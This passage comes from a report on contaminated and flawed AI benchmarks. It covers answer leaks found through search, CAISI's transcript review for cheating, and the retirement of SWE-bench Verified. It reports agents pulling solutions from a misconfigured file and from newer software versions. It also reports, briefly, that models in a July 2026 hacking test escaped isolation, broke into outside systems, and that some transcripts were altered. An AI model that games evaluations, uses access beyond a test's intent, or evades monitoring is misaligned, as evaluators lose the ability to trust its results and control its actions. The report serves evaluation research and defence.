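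Checking the text of retrieved pages helps, but it can still miss reworded questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports web searches for 513 MMLU questions. The correct answer appeared in the top five results for 25.3% of them, but only 13.8% also shared enough 8-word sequences with the results to count as contaminated. The remaining cases may be paraphrased questions, or pages that happen to contain the words of the answer. Wang and colleagues instead had a language model judge whether a page revealed the answer. On one benchmark with human labels, it caught 83% of the leaks with no false positives.

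A stronger measure is to isolate the test, either by disconnecting it from the internet or by letting agents search only a fixed collection of pages, although the test then provides less evidence of how well they would handle the live web. The collection also needs checking for leaked answers. One commercial agent that appears to search mainly curated sources found no leaked MedQA answers, but it found leaks for 78% of the questions in PubMedQA, a test built from the same kind of medical articles the agent searches.

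Answers can also be inside the test environment. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes a 2025 review of test records at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Agents had found a solution to a hacking challenge in a configuration file that evaluators had left accessible by mistake. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix old bugs in real software, CAISI had allowed internet access so agents could install the programs they needed. OpenAI's o3 used it to read newer versions of the software, where the bug was already fixed.

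Transcript review can reveal such shortcuts after the test. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving a language model a list of known shortcuts for each benchmark, with examples of what should and should not count. People then confirmed the cases of successful cheating. The review found that agents had solved the task by looking up a solution in at least 0.3% of transcripts for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and at least 0.1% for SWE-bench Verified.

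At these rates, CAISI is right to warn that spot checks may not be enough. If 0.3% of transcripts contain a shortcut, a random sample of 100 has a 74% chance of containing none. Commercial agents pose a more basic problem for outside auditors because they may show only their answers and sources, not the full record of a search.

Some developers combine these measures. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes blocking a list of sources and having another Claude model review every transcript. Anthropic marked an answer as wrong if the review confirmed that the model had retrieved it from a page about the test. This removes the benefit of the leak but may slightly understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those questions anyway. Rerunning those questions with the page blocked would be fairer.

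Isolation and transcripts can both fail against a capable model. In July 2026, models in a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into outside systems, and some transcripts had been altered. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the environment's boundary separately.

### Tests that developers have retired

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, eighteen months after introducing it. Its 500 tasks come from public software projects that many model developers use as training data. OpenAI used one model to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for knowledge of the tasks. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original bug fix or specific details of the task description.

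GPT-5.2 also showed signs of contamination when it solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced it. This may be derivative rather than direct contamination, since the model could have learned the detail from the project's own release notes even if the benchmark had been kept private.

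OpenAI's evidence shows exposure but does not include an estimate of how many points it added. Faulty tasks were a separate reason to retire the benchmark. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 often failed and found serious problems in 82 of them (59.4%). If a model could solve none of these 82 without inside knowledge, its highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure progress even without contamination.

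OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer signs of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions, while others accepted incomplete ones. A less contaminated benchmark is no improvement if it grades answers incorrectly, so replacing a benchmark also requires checking the new one.

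Evaluators can sometimes repair a benchmark instead of retiring it. For SWE-bench tasks, Angulo and colleagues cite evidence that removing access to later versions of the software lowers scores. Scores from before and after such a repair are not directly comparable, so evaluators would have to retest older models to measure progress.

### When broad coverage is the goal

All these designs assume that a benchmark should measure how well a model handles unfamiliar problems. If developers instead aim to cover every common task in training, the shallow gains that Spiesberger and colleagues describe may be enough for many customers.

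The researchers reply that developers should then say so, which means presenting a score as evidence only about the tasks covered in training and close variations on them. They add that a model that could fill every gap between familiar examples might still be unable to go beyond them.

Whether test tasks resemble the training data matters more for some decisions than others. A company that wants routine database scripts can rely on a test of routine database scripts, even if the model was trained on thousands of similar ones. A government judging whether a model could find new kinds of security flaws needs evidence from problems without close equivalents in the training data. Developers could serve both by reporting separate scores for familiar and newly designed types of task, and explaining how they decided which were familiar.
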